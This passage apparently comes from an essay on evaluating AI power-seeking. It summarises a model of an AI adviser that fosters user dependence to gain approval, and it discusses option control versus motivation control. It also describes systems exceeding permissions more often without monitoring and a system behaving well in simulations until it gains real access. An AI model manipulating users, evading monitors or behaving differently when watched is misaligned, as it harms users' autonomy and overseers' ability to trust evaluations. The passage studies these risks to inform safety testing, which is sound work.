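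In Oberman's main example, reliance doesn't fade. A message that encourages dependence reduces the adviser's approval by 0.1 units now. If ε starts at zero, the message raises it by 0.01, and the adviser gets an extra 0.01 units of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round at 0.95 times the one before.

If a session lasts 15 rounds, the adviser gains later approval worth 0.097 by encouraging dependence in the first round, which is less than it loses by doing so. With 16 rounds it gains 0.102, which is more than it loses. The adviser's best policy is therefore never to encourage dependence in 15-round sessions but to do so in 16-round ones. A 15-round test would show no tendency to gain influence, although the adviser's rewards were the same in both cases.

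If the relationship continues indefinitely, the adviser does best to encourage dependence for 64 rounds and then stop, when 47% of the person's behaviour follows the advice. An adviser that valued each round at 0.99 times the one before would continue until about 90% did. The person's goals have not changed, but in the worst case they can secure only the part of their old results that doesn't depend on the adviser.

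This is a problem for a combined score because capacity and propensity now affect each other. The length of the relationship affects whether the adviser chooses to seek influence, and those choices determine how much influence it has later. Multiplying capacity by propensity on the first day would give zero, since the adviser starts with no influence.

Oberman shows that a check at launch can't fix this, because the adviser's influence can grow during the conversation. A permanent cap on that influence limits how much the adviser can reduce the person's ability to secure good results, though the adviser may still have a reason to push up to the cap. Wiping its influence often enough removes that reason. Neither measure undoes decisions the person has already made on bad advice, and both give up some of the benefit people get from advisers that remember them.

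In this deliberately simple model, a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway, whereas real people often use advice to make a plan of their own. The model also assumes that people approve more of an adviser as they come to rely on it. If they became more critical instead, encouraging dependence might never be worthwhile. The exact switch at 16 rounds comes from invented numbers, so it shows only that session length can matter. Real systems would need testing over long relationships.

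### Changing motives and changing options

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to prevent unwanted power-seeking. Motivation control shapes what an AI system wants, and option control shapes what it can do and what would follow if it did. People use both to prevent theft, teaching children that stealing is wrong and putting locks on doors. He thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on the extremes, where people either trust a system with any amount of power or rely entirely on restricting it.

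The employee's case shows how option control differs from changing someone's motives. If her company repairs its payment system, her chance of success falls from 90% to 50% and she stops stealing, though she wants the money as much as before. A better salary is also option control. If it raises the value of her present life from 20 to 25, she needs an 85% chance of success before she would steal, instead of 77%. If the company persuaded her to feel as strongly about lying and stealing as her colleague does, she would stay honest whatever her chance of success.

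Limiting an agent's options can reduce its measured propensity to seek power without changing its motives. Suppose an AI system tries to exceed its permissions in 10% of runs without monitoring and in 1% of runs with it. The 1% figure is useful while the monitoring works, but it is weak evidence of what the system would do after finding a way around it. Developers can learn more by separately varying the monitoring, the chance of success and the value of staying within its permissions, and seeing which changes the result.

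Two systems with the same combined score may need different kinds of control. Suppose one system takes 80% of a possible gain of 10 units and another takes 8% of a possible gain of 100. Both score 8, but the first overreaches at almost every opportunity, so its developers should probably work on its motives before giving it more access. The second already passes up most of its opportunities, and removing permissions it doesn't need may be easier than making it more restrained.

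If the first system received the second system's access, its developers would have to measure its propensity again. The same is true of a system with a low score, because a rate of 1% with access to a single computer is weak evidence about the rate with access to a whole network, where the system would have more methods, a better chance of success and more to gain. Developers therefore need to test a system again whenever its access, skill or length of use increases.

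Testing a system with real access may eventually become too dangerous. Carlsmith separates cases in which a failure would be limited from those in which it could lead to a permanent loss of human control. In the first kind of case, developers can measure what a system does with real permissions and correct any problems they find. In the second, they would have to rely on simulations, and a system that recognised the simulation could have a reason to behave well until it had real access.
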